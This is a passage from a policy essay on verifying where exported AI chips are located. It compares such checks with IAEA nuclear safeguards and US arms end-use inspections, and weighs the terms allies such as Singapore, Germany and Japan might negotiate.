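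The parties could design the guarantee processor together and justify every choice to one another. If they trusted each other too little for that, each bloc could build its own processor and the device could require the two to agree. As an illustration, Aarne and Petrie have this raising the overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. In one version, the device locks down if the processors disagree. This defeats a backdoor in either processor, but it also lets either bloc stop the chip by making its own processor give the wrong answer. That version would therefore suit an ally worried about shut-off poorly.

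### Nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards show that states, including Germany and Japan, will accept intrusive checks if they have agreed to the limits. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency and keep accounts of it. Inspectors check these accounts against their own measurements and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. A country can object to a particular inspector, and the agency must protect commercial secrets.

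During negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, West Germany and others were reluctant to accept inspections. They feared that inspectors would steal industrial secrets and that countries with nuclear weapons, which were exempt, would gain a commercial advantage. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear sites to the same inspections. The IAEA has used that offer sparingly, but the offer helped to answer the complaint. The Chip Security Act exempts chips in the United States, so a similar offer to check some American data centres would be a small concession.

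Countries could choose whether to accept expanded nuclear safeguards, but Nvidia's customers have no comparable right to refuse an update to its terms. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them, and in 1997 the IAEA introduced a protocol that gave them wider access. Most countries signed it, but Brazil and Argentina still have not.

The comparison with IAEA safeguards fails in several ways. The IAEA answers to its member states, but BIS answers only to the US government, and the chip supplier is also American. Safeguards are designed to detect the same offence in every country. American chip controls mainly target China, which would never join such a scheme on those terms. Eight kilograms of plutonium, the IAEA's rough measure of enough for a bomb, is dangerous whoever holds it, but a few hundred AI chips in a hospital are ordinary equipment.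 An international chip agency would also take years to set up, and the chips it was meant to count might be obsolete by then.

An older bilateral deal may be a more useful model. In 2009 the Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and in return the United States agreed to civilian nuclear cooperation. The United States also promised terms no less favourable than those it gave any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. An ally that accepted location checks could ask for a similar clause, so that it would automatically get the same terms if Washington later gave a neighbour easier access to chips or lighter monitoring.

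### American inspectors already count allies' weapons

Allies have long let the US government check what they do with American arms. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers weapons that companies sell directly, and the Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers sales between governments. For especially sensitive equipment, such as Stinger missiles and some night-vision devices, American officials visit the buyer's storage sites and compare serial numbers with US records. Allied armed forces accept these visits as a condition of sale.

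This suggests that serial-number checks are tolerable even at military sites, as long as both governments agree to them in advance. It would be odd for a defence ministry that lets Americans count its missiles to object to any count of its GPUs.

Arms monitoring is much narrower, though. The buyer is usually a government that signed the contract, while most AI chips go to companies, whose government may have had no say in Nvidia's terms. Arms inspectors visit occasionally, but Fleet Intelligence reports every minute by default. Stored missiles sit idle between visits, so counting them reveals little about the country's economy. Physical counts are also sometimes late. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported overdue inventories for 59%, by value, of the sensitive equipment sent to Ukraine, although inventories are unusually hard to carry out during a war.

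### Different allies would want different terms

The obvious thing for Singapore and Malaysia to ask for in return for accepting monitoring is relief from the new licences. They could propose that a local company whose chips pass random checks for a year be allowed to buy more by reporting the sale instead of applying for a licence, as American-owned companies already do. They can ask BIS, before comments close in January, to include this in the final version of the November rule.

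Germany and Japan have no such licence requirement to escape, so they would have more reason to ask for guarantees that location checks would reveal only a chip's region, that records would be held under their own jurisdiction, and that compulsory telemetry and remote shut-off would be banned in writing. Washington might agree because it wants their cooperation on chipmaking equipment. If their only reason to accept monitoring were the risk of being treated like Singapore, they might comply, but they would have good reason to start paying for a second supplier.
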